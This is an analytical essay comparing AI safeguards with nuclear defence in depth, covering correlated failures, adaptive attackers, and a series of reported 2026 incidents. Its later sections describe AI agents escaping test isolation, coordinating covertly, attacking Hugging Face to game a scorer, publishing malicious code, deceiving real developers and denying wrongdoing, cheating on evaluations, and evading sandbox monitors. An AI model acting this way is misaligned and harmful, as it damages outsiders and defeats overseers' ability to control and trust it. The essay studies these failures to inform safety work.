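One generator, at unit 6, kept running. It was cooled by air, whereas most of the others depended on seawater pumps at the shore, and it stood above the flood. Workers also connected it to unit 5, and neither reactor melted. Two other air-cooled generators stood above the basements too, but their switches and some other parts were in the basements and flooded. A backup can therefore differ from the others in all the obvious ways and still fail with them because they share one vulnerable part.

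The IAEA warned in its 1996 document that a flood or an earthquake could cause an accident and also disable the means of coping with it. Its 2015 report found that this happened at Fukushima. The flood struck the first three levels of defence at once, and the loss of power and instruments then left staff unable to carry out the fourth. Before the accident, the plant's operator had calculated that a tsunami of about that height was possible, but it was still evaluating the result and had added no further protection. The IAEA concluded that defence in depth "remains valid" but that each level needs more independence and diversity.

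Multiplying the safeguards' failure probabilities is therefore valid in a nuclear power station only to the extent that engineers have made the safeguards independent. They do this by putting redundant equipment in separate fire zones, using different kinds of pump, and placing generators at different heights, all of which is expensive.

### Layers around an AI model

AI companies have adopted the nuclear term "defence in depth". Dung and Mai note that OpenAI lists it among its core safety principles and that Google DeepMind relies on it in its plans against misuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries, includes a Swiss cheese diagram and compares AI safeguards to vaccines, masks and hand-washing, which together can greatly reduce infections although none works every time.

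Some of these safeguards shape the model during training, some watch or restrict it while people use it, and others help people trace what it has produced. Bengio and colleagues give the strengths and weaknesses of each, including these:

| Safeguard | What it does | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Curating the training data | Removes dangerous material before the model learns from it | Filtering errors, especially in huge datasets |
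| Training on human feedback | Rewards answers that people rate as helpful and harmless | Can teach the model to flatter or deceive |
| Filters | Block harmful requests and answers | Need extra computing power and miss some attacks |
| Chain-of-thought monitors | Check the reasoning a model writes out before it answers | The written reasoning can be misleading |
| Human oversight | Lets a person override the system | People trust the system too much or can't keep up with it |
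| Sandboxing | Keeps an AI agent away from the internet or important files | The agent can't do work that requires them |
| Watermarks | Mark content as AI-made | People can remove or forge them |

Any one of these weaknesses may be tolerable if another safeguard covers it. But a list of separate weaknesses doesn't show how often the safeguards fail together, and there are several reasons to expect they sometimes will.

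One reason AI safeguards can fail together is that many of them learn from similar data. Bengio and colleagues report that chatbots are more likely to take harmful actions in languages that are rare in their training data. If the developer builds the filters from similar models, the filters may be weak in the same languages. A request in one of those languages could then get past both the model's training and the filters for the same reason, much as the water reached all the generators in the basements.

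Safeguards can also weaken each other. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning is useful only while that reasoning is honest. If developers train the model to produce reasoning that looks harmless, it can learn to write misleading reasoning. The monitor then reports fewer problems, and the developers may think their training has worked. Similarly, a human reviewer who knows that filters have already checked an answer may read it less carefully.

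A single event can also remove several layers at once. The filters, the monitors and the system for closing accounts all run on the developer's computers. Somebody who downloads an open model or steals a closed one gets a copy without them, and can then train away many of the safeguards inside the model. Curating the training data is harder to undo, because teaching a model knowledge it never had is harder than removing its refusals. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which removing harmful examples from the data resisted malicious retraining ten times more effectively than defences added afterwards.

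Some safeguards don't depend on the model, such as controls on the chemicals needed for a biological attack. These are probably the most independent, since a flaw in a chatbot's training doesn't affect a chemical supplier's checks on its customers. But Bengio and colleagues caution that layered protection suits accidents, malfunctions and misuse better than *systemic* risks, such as widespread job losses. Safeguards can stop misuse somewhere between the request and the harm, whereas mass unemployment could result from millions of ordinary uses that every safeguard correctly allowed.

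### Do alignment techniques fail together?

The most direct study of correlated failure in AI safety is the one by Dung and Mai. Its final version, Dung and Mai (2026), appeared that July in the proceedings of a conference on safe and ethical AI. They looked at seven techniques for *alignment*, which means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend:

- *Human feedback*: people rate a model's answers, and training pushes it towards answers with high ratings.
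- *AI feedback*: another AI system does some or all of the rating, following written principles.
- *Weak-to-strong generalisation*: a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, in the hope that the model will do better than its teacher.
- *Debate*: two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, and a human judge picks the winner.
- *Representation engineering*: researchers find patterns inside the model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and adjust them directly.
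- *Scientist AI*: developers build a system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals in the world.
- *Iterated amplification*: a person splits a hard task among weaker AI systems, developers train a stronger system on the combined result, and the process repeats.

They then asked how each technique would cope with seven conditions. *Cost* means that developers may be unwilling or unable to use the technique, for example because it makes their products less capable. *Capability* means that AI becomes extremely capable or improves in a sudden jump. *Deception* means that models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned, and *collusion* means that AI systems work together to undermine the checks on them. *Emergent misalignment* is an effect researchers discovered in 2025, when models they had trained on the narrow task of writing insecure code began to misbehave in unrelated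 areas. *Judging* means that checking a piece of work is not much easier than doing it. *Generalisation* means that a model carries its training over to new situations in dangerous ways, such as being honest only in circumstances that resemble its training.

In the table, "yes" means that the condition could make the technique fail.

| Technique | Cost | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Judging | Generalisation |
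|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI feedback | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | ? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | ? | No | ? | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | ? | ? | No | No | Yes |

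A question mark means that Dung and Mai consider the answer unclear or give conflicting answers. For example, they mark iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion in their table, but write in the text that it may be prone to both.

Dung and Mai assessed each of the 49 combinations by arguing from the existing literature, and ran no experiments. They reason that human feedback fails for extremely capable systems because people can't tell whether a statement far beyond their understanding is true. It isn't vulnerable to collusion, because the ratings come from people and no small group of them controls the result. Debate should expose a deceptive system, since its opponent gains by pointing out the deception, but a human may be no better at judging two superintelligent debaters than a gorilla would be at judging two humans. Representation engineering might teach a model to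 hide its deception better instead of removing it.

The first three techniques share almost all their weaknesses, partly because they are all cheap and fit the way companies already build models. All three adjust a model that has already learned most of its abilities from an enormous amount of text, and they assume that someone can judge its answers. Dung and Mai conclude that relying on these three alone carries a high risk. One experiment they cite supports this. Researchers trained a model to misbehave whenever its instructions contained a certain trigger, and three standard safety techniques together failed to remove the behaviour.

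The techniques with the fewest weaknesses, Scientist AI and iterated amplification, are also the most expensive. Companies in a race are unlikely to choose them, so Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects might. They think Scientist AI is the more practical of the two, because it doesn't need people to break down every task. For the companies, the most promising combination is debate with representation engineering, since the two share only one clear weakness, dangerous generalisation. But nobody has shown that debate works in a leading model, or that the two techniques are compatible. Dangerous generalisation affects every technique except Scientist AI, and Dung and Mai call it one of the most pressing subjects for research.

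They also conclude, more generally, that a mediocre technique with unusual weaknesses may be more worth funding than a good one with familiar weaknesses. Suppose the existing safeguard fails 10 percent of the time. If a new technique fails 5 percent of the time, but only in cases where the existing safeguard also fails, then both fail in 5 percent of cases. If another technique fails 30 percent of the time, but independently of the existing safeguard, then both fail in 3 percent of cases. A laboratory that tested each new technique separately would choose the one with the 5 percent failure rate, even though the other adds more protection.

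Nobody can calculate a joint failure rate from the table, because a "yes" means only that there is a chance of failure worth worrying about. Two techniques with the same "yes" might fail in different cases. For instance, a sudden jump in capability might be large enough to defeat one but not the other. The "cost" column covers a different kind of problem, since a technique that nobody can afford is never used in the first place. Dung and Mai also left out monitoring, safety testing and regulation, which may have different weaknesses from methods that change the model itself. They present the analysis as exploratory and expect others to revise it.

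Even so, it seems to be the first systematic attempt to answer the question. Dung told Foom, an online magazine, that he was surprised and concerned that two academics had to do such basic work when the companies already promised defence in depth.

A company could test how often two filters miss the same harmful requests by running 1,000 known examples through each filter separately. If each filter misses 100 and the misses are independent, about ten requests should get past both. If 60 do, the second filter catches only 40 of the 100 requests that the first one missed, instead of about 90. The test covers only attacks the company already knows about, and the overlap could be larger for new ones.

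### When somebody looks for the holes

An *adaptive adversary* is an opponent who studies the defences and adapts to get past them. A reader who commented on the Foom article objected that correlation between failures doesn't matter against such an opponent, who can make failures coincide that never would by chance. A hospital is safe most of the time if the holes in its safeguards rarely line up. But a burglar can choose both the day and the route, so the defender has to check whether any way through exists, however rarely it appears.

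An adversary can also learn from failed attempts. A lock with three ten-digit dials has 1,000 combinations, so a thief who learns only whether the lock has opened may need 1,000 tries. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, the thief can solve one dial at a time and needs at most 30. Safeguards lose much of their combined strength in the same way if an attacker can find out which of them blocked a request. Once an attacker finds a way through, it keeps working until somebody closes it, whereas holes that line up by chance soon move out of line.

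Dismissing the study of correlation altogether, however, goes too far. An adversary can only use weaknesses that exist, and a set of safeguards is harder to get past when defeating each one takes different skills, as with a chatbot's refusals and a laboratory supplier's checks. Two of Dung and Mai's seven conditions, deception and collusion, also involve AI systems that work against their overseers, so the analysis isn't limited to accidents.

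Layers can help against an intelligent opponent in another way, which doesn't require independence. *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security* explains that the physical barriers protecting a nuclear site from thieves and saboteurs are not independent layers, because they all serve to detect or delay an intruder until somebody responds. Suppose a thief needs two minutes to cut the fence, three to force a door and ten to open the vault. The thief can defeat each barrier, but if cutting the fence sets off an alarm and the guards arrive 12 minutes later, they get there before the thief can open the vault. If the alarm is broken, the barriers are nearly useless. The trenches of the First World War worked in much the same way, by slowing the enemy while the defenders brought up reserves.

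This mechanism exists for AI where a company monitors its users and can act on what it sees. The earlier attacker, who succeeds in 0.1 percent of attempts, is practically certain to succeed eventually if attempts are unlimited. But if each failed attempt carries a 5 percent chance of a permanent ban, the attacker's chance of ever succeeding falls to about 2 percent. This calculation assumes that the attacker can't open another account, so checks on customers' identities matter as much as the filter. If the attacker downloads the model, the company can't see failed attempts or ban the attacker from using it.

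### One strong wall or several weak ones?

Extra layers may still not be worth adding if the attacker is skilled enough. In the online forum essay *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, OscarD (2025) argues that an attacker above a certain level of skill can pass any number of weaker defences with very little extra effort. Ordinary firewalls, antivirus programs and access controls don't stop government hackers who have found a flaw that nobody else knows about, and adding more such defences doesn't help.

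An attacker's skill can act as a shared cause of failure across safeguards. Suppose each of three safeguards stops 90 percent of attackers. If the safeguards fail independently, only 0.1 percent of attackers get through. If the same skilled 10 percent can defeat all three, then 10 percent get through, and two of the safeguards add nothing. The combined defence is then only as strong as its strongest layer, so the defender would do better to spend the money on improving that layer.

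OscarD thinks this is a serious problem for AI because the opponent may be a powerful government or an AI system more capable than people. OscarD would prefer to show that a superintelligent system is safe with one strong argument that people could check step by step, rather than with several weaker ones. The essay also warns that researchers might keep adding small protections because the central problem, making such a system want what people want, is so difficult. But OscarD concedes that such strong arguments are hard to find, and that even one that seems conclusive may contain a mistake nobody has noticed, which is still a reason to have a second safeguard.

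Another reader replied that safety engineers build the best barrier they can, assume it may fail anyway, and add another, rather than choosing between many leaky barriers and one good one. On this view, having several barriers is no excuse for making any of them weaker. OscarD answered that money and staff are limited, so somebody always has to decide between strengthening one barrier and adding another.

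OscarD is right about budgets, but the reader described the nuclear rule correctly. The IAEA's 1996 document states that having several elements of defence in depth doesn't justify running a plant when one of them is missing. AI companies that promise defence in depth have borrowed the idea of layers, but the nuclear rule is harder to keep in a competitive market. A company that followed it would take its chatbot offline whenever its misuse detection failed, even if its filters were working well.

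## What changes when the hazard can plan, act and copy itself?

Reinforcing a nuclear power station has no effect on the next earthquake, but reinforcing a bank's vault may lead the next robber to follow the manager home instead. A lesson about defence learned from a danger like an earthquake can therefore fail when people apply it to a danger that responds to defences.

An earthquake doesn't respond to defences, and a pathogen responds without foresight. When doctors prescribe an antibiotic widely, they kill the susceptible bacteria, and any with a protective mutation multiply in their place. This often takes years, and each step has to start from bacteria that already exist. A human attacker can study a defence before touching it, as the burglars who watched the depot did, and can then switch to a completely different plan.

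### Where do AI agents belong?

The best evidence comes from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company had cut the agents off from the internet but let them install software from an internal store. In May, agents began leaving each other notes in the store, and in late June some took control of it. OpenAI took the store offline on 5 July, blocked the routes it knew about, and restarted the tests on 7 July. On 8 July, agents found a new way to leave notes and a new way onto the internet.

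METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, worked with the research group Redwood Research on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, running code on its production systems and copying four private code repositories. The totals are estimates, because the investigators had six days at OpenAI and relied on AI systems they call "often-unreliable" for much of the reading.

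The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how an automatic scorer worked. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks. Within hours they worked out how to produce the correct answers anyway, but they believed the scorer would read their records and disqualify any agent that had cheated. OpenAI had never set up that check, so the agents could have handed in their answers and passed.

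Hundreds of agents therefore changed their plans because of a defence that didn't exist. Earthquakes and bacteria can't do that, so these agents are more like the burglar. But unlike a burglar, who chooses what to steal, these agents were still trying to pass the test OpenAI had given them, and their activity dropped off when their runs ended.

AI systems may also adapt through training, a slower process that resembles evolution. OpenAI notes that it trained the main model involved during weeks when agents were already using the store to communicate. If runs that used the store this way scored better, training would have reinforced the habit, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. The METR investigation didn't cover training, so this is a guess. If it is correct, a developer has to deal with both a model that plans around defences and a training process that may make later versions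 better at it.

### Is AI like a disease?

Manheim (2024) argues in *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* that comparing AI to pathogens misleads more than it helps. Pathogens do seem a better comparison than earthquakes, because they adapt and spread.

A pathogen has to get into a host's body, and bodies change slowly, have evolved defences, and have been studied extensively. AI could also do harm through computers, power grids, markets, courts and governments, hardly any of which evolved or were designed to withstand an attack. Manheim also compares the safeguards against each danger. Those against disease include health systems, decades of work on laboratory safety, a treaty against biological weapons, and reporting rules, but Manheim found few counterparts for AI in 2024. Scientists who handle dangerous germs also have a selfish reason to follow safety rules, since they could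 be the first to fall ill, which isn't true of people who train AI models.

Manheim's estimate that annual spending on managing AI risk was a few tens of millions of dollars at best is out of date, because the OpenAI Foundation's resilience grants alone will exceed that. Later events have supported the point about the many routes of attack, since AI agents have targeted both software and the people who maintain it.

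One reader objected that pathogens also attack crops and ecosystems. Manheim replied that plants and animals, like people, are fairly fixed targets with evolved defences. Another reader doubted that immunology is well understood, since an immunologist asked whether a new vaccine would trigger an autoimmune reaction would say to run the trials. Manheim replied that scientists agree that trials, though slow and expensive, settle the question, whereas nobody has an agreed way to verify that an AI system is safe before deploying it. That difference seems more important than how much anyone knows about the immune system.

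The most probing objection came from a commenter, Steve, who argued that an analogy can only be helpful or unhelpful for a particular purpose. He and Manheim have much the same cardiovascular system but probably different tastes in films, so whether they are more alike than different depends on the purpose of the comparison. Steve is right, and this is the reason for testing one lesson at a time. Manheim replied that many people do make the sweeping claim, for example that AI needs the same regulation as pathogens. He accepted some narrower claims, including that COVID-19 taught the world to act early against something that grows exponentially.

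That lesson held early in the pandemic because cases were doubling every few days, and each week of delay left several times as many to deal with. It would apply to AI only if something dangerous about AI were doubling too.

### Growing between defences

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, tracks how well they perform cyber tasks. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that AISI estimates this performance has doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. In November 2025, the institute had estimated a doubling time of eight months.

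Suppose a hospital takes two years to replace its old computers. By this measure, AI would become about 34 times as capable in that time at the faster rate, or eight times as capable at the slower rate. The measure doesn't translate directly into damage, and AISI is unsure whether the recent pace will last. Coastal engineers can build a sea wall with decades of margin because the sea rises by millimetres a year, but nobody knows how much margin a hospital would need to stay safe from AI for two years.

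Growth in AI capability can also weaken a defence that nobody has attacked. Monitors that read a model's reasoning depend on the model needing to write it down. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技 gives some of the figures in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Without writing out any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model managed only six-minute problems. A monitor that was adequate for the earlier models could miss much more of what GPT-6 Astra does.

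In another test, AISI asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15 percent for earlier models. The 45 percent figure excludes the 64 percent of its runs in which the model refused. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

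Unlike a flood, AI can also help defenders as it becomes more capable. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) quotes an engineer at Mozilla, which has spent the year using successive Claude models to find flaws in its Firefox browser. Each round left fewer and subtler flaws. But Mozilla can send repairs to its users quickly, while hospitals with old equipment often can't fix their systems as fast, so more capable AI probably widens the gap between the best and worst defended.

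### Means that nobody chose

Engineers can map where a flood will go because water runs downhill. An AI agent's behavior is much harder to predict, because training rewards the agent for finishing tasks and leaves most of the method open. When the expected method fails, a capable agent tries others, including some its developers would have forbidden if they had thought of them.

AI models often cheat in tests. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that when AISI ran five leading models 475 times each, all five cheated, for example by looking up answers online or targeting unrelated systems. More capable models weren't more likely to cheat, so AISI attributes the behaviour mainly to how developers trained them. AISI doesn't think the models were trying to deceive anyone, although they admitted to wrongdoing less than half the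 time when asked.

Testing an AI model can harm outsiders. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which Claude models got into real organisations' systems during tests. An outside partner had built the tests and told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but had left the internet connected by mistake. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the main public library of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a credential from one of them to get into a security company's database. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target and deleted some of the company's records.

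In July, Anthropic had described the cases it then knew of as closer to operational failures, since the models' outputs repeatedly described everything as simulated. It later reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model's actions hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now blames recklessness and "biased reasoning", meaning that the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, no coordination between agents, and no goal beyond the assigned task.

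A test that AISI ran in the same month was worse in these respects. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that a Mythos 5 agent mistook two real software developers for targets. It created fake people online, had one of them vouch for malicious code submitted by another, and pressed a developer by email to accept it. When a bystander warned that the code was malicious, the agent denied wrongdoing and replaced the code with a new version. The developer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm. In a separate run, an agent left its account details where other agents could find them.

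Several of these cases involved a task with no proper solution. Many of the July agents had impossible tasks, and an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abandon its task. Checking that tasks are solvable and giving agents a way to give up might prevent some of this behavior with little effort, but not all of it, because in ordinary work nobody knows beforehand which tasks are impossible.

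### Many copies, one flaw

Once a company has trained a model, it can run thousands of copies, limited mainly by the supply of computers. The copies share any flaws from training. A habit that appears in one task in a thousand might go unnoticed in a human employee, but a model that performs a million tasks a day would show it about a thousand times.

Almost all the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on one internal OpenAI model. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) attributes roughly 5 percent of the activity to a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Of 533 agents that had been using the shared message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 percent soon joined in. They recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but thought it would help their peers. One exception, shown in an excerpt in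 the report, was an agent that declined to take part after concluding that another agent's uploads were malicious.

The 90 percent figure overstates how alike the copies were. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and most never used the board. Those that did had spent hours influencing each other in a group devoted largely to cheating. Anthropic's figures are better evidence of a shared flaw, because its agents worked alone. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs of AISI's test. Copies share a tendency, but whether it shows in a particular run depends on the circumstances and partly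 on chance.

Using models from several companies may offer less protection than hoped. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the AISI incident in a simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked even in cases where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The problem was most prominent in Mythos 5, but they found similar results in other companies' models.

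Bacteria also copy themselves, and with far fewer resources, so copying alone doesn't distinguish AI from a disease. The bigger difference is that AI copies can quickly share what one of them learns. When one July agent discovered a way to extract data from Hugging Face, hundreds were using it within hours. Some agents risked failing their own tests so that the others could learn how the scorer behaved.

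That weakens deterrence, which works on burglars because each has only one life and can lose years of it in prison. When a company bans an account or ends a run, a group of agents loses one member but may keep what that agent discovered. The group in July still depended on people, though, because OpenAI had launched every agent in it and could have stopped them all.

### Did people open the door?

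Sceptics can fairly object that these agents didn't get loose unaided. ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026) notes that all the incidents followed a deliberate decision to remove safeguards for a test. How the agents reached the internet varied:

| Incident | How agents got online | Runs involved | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Exploited an unknown flaw in the software store | About 700 agents | Many runs stopped on 12 July, and Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July |
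| Anthropic's four incidents | A testing partner's mistake | 7 | Anthropic found them later in its records |
| AISI test, July 2026 | AISI allowed it | 10, including 9 of Mythos 5 | AISI shut the runs down |

Soon after the first disclosures, Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos argued in *When AI doesn't know the target is real* that the incidents were mainly a failure of containment, and that the basic practices of the past three decades still decide the outcome. Anthropic partly agrees, since it believes proper isolation of the tests would have prevented its four incidents. But McKerchar's title repeats the models' own claim that they didn't know the target was real, a claim Anthropic has since come to doubt. The argument also fits the OpenAI case less well, because OpenAI had tried to isolate its agents and had repaired the barrier days before they got through it again. Stricter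 isolation might have held, but isolation has to keep getting stricter as agents improve.

Operators can also still switch these systems off. AISI ended its runs within about an hour of the first alert. Broad and Metz say that companies can do the same today, but that some experts fear future systems will resist. The difficulty in the July attack was more ordinary, because the off switch worked but nobody knew there was a reason to use it. On 27 June, an alert led OpenAI's staff to agents using the software store to communicate, and the staff decided they didn't need to stop the run. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't know the attack was under way. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had cut the agents off.

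Some experts think all this is still a long way from catastrophe. Oren Etzioni, for example, said he would worry about an escaped virus first. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne who sits on an OpenAI advisory council on frontier risk, says in the Los Angeles Times article *How AI could put humanity at risk* that the doomsday arguments "just don't really hold water". He says AI companies like them because they attract a certain kind of recruit. That may explain why the arguments are popular, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. The same article gives a more useful reason for doubt. RAND researchers concluded in 2025 that AI could not then cause the use of nuclear weapons, because the systems that control them have strict safeguards. They said this could change if governments brought AI into those decisions, or if it got unauthorised access.

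One of the people who investigated the July attack was more alarmed, calling it "a major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Both reactions can be reasonable. The incidents show that agents will break into computers that nobody told them to attack. We learn little from them about whether agents could do much worse, which depends partly on what people connect the agents to.

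### What an earthquake doesn't have

Unlike natural hazards, AI has makers whom courts can hold liable. Eight American states, for example, are suing OpenAI over ChatGPT. A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it. This incentive is weaker for a catastrophe, because a company can't pay more than it owns.

Liability also depends on evidence, and the maker holds most of it. OpenAI chose the dates that METR's investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. METR says that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions was lost. A reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* wanted the law to make companies accept independent investigations of serious incidents, with the access that American air crash investigators get.

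Researchers can study an AI model before its release and repeat an event with one detail changed, whereas seismologists cannot rerun an earthquake with softer soil. Anthropic, for example, altered the evidence shown to Mythos 5 and observed how it responded. The developer can then change the hazard itself. In more than 1,800 test scenarios, most of which a model could solve only by escaping a deliberately weak sandbox, Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox 39 percent of the time. The rate was 21 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 3.1 percent for Mythos 5.2.

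A model can become better at escaping while becoming less inclined to do it. AISI found that Mythos 5.2 escapes more successfully than earlier models, but it had told the models to try, so the finding doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 is more inclined to escape. A developer has to track both ability and inclination, since someone who steals the model could train away its restraint without removing its ability to escape.

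Outside testers help too. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* explains that AISI tests models before their release and passes its findings to the developers, but can't approve or ban anything. Tests can also miss the problem, as Anthropic's own checks did before its incidents. 凤凰网科技 reports that in a pre-release test by UK AISI, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 percent of runs. Levee inspectors don't have this difficulty, because a levee works the same way whether or not anyone is inspecting it.

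Test results will be too reassuring if models behave better when they suspect a test, but the opposite can also happen. In a case described in OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, models that often reasoned about how they were being assessed respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests. Perhaps they took the tests for puzzles in which the goal was to get past the warning. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so tests remain useful for comparing models, even when they can't predict how often a model will misbehave.

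Finally, people can decide not to build a particular AI system, or to build it later, which was the objection to comparing AI to a tsunami. The July attack shows how early they may have to decide. A prototype that OpenAI never intended to release was behind most of the attack, and it did the damage during a safety test. A rule that covered only released models would not have applied, so the decisions that mattered were whether to train the model and what to connect it to during testing.
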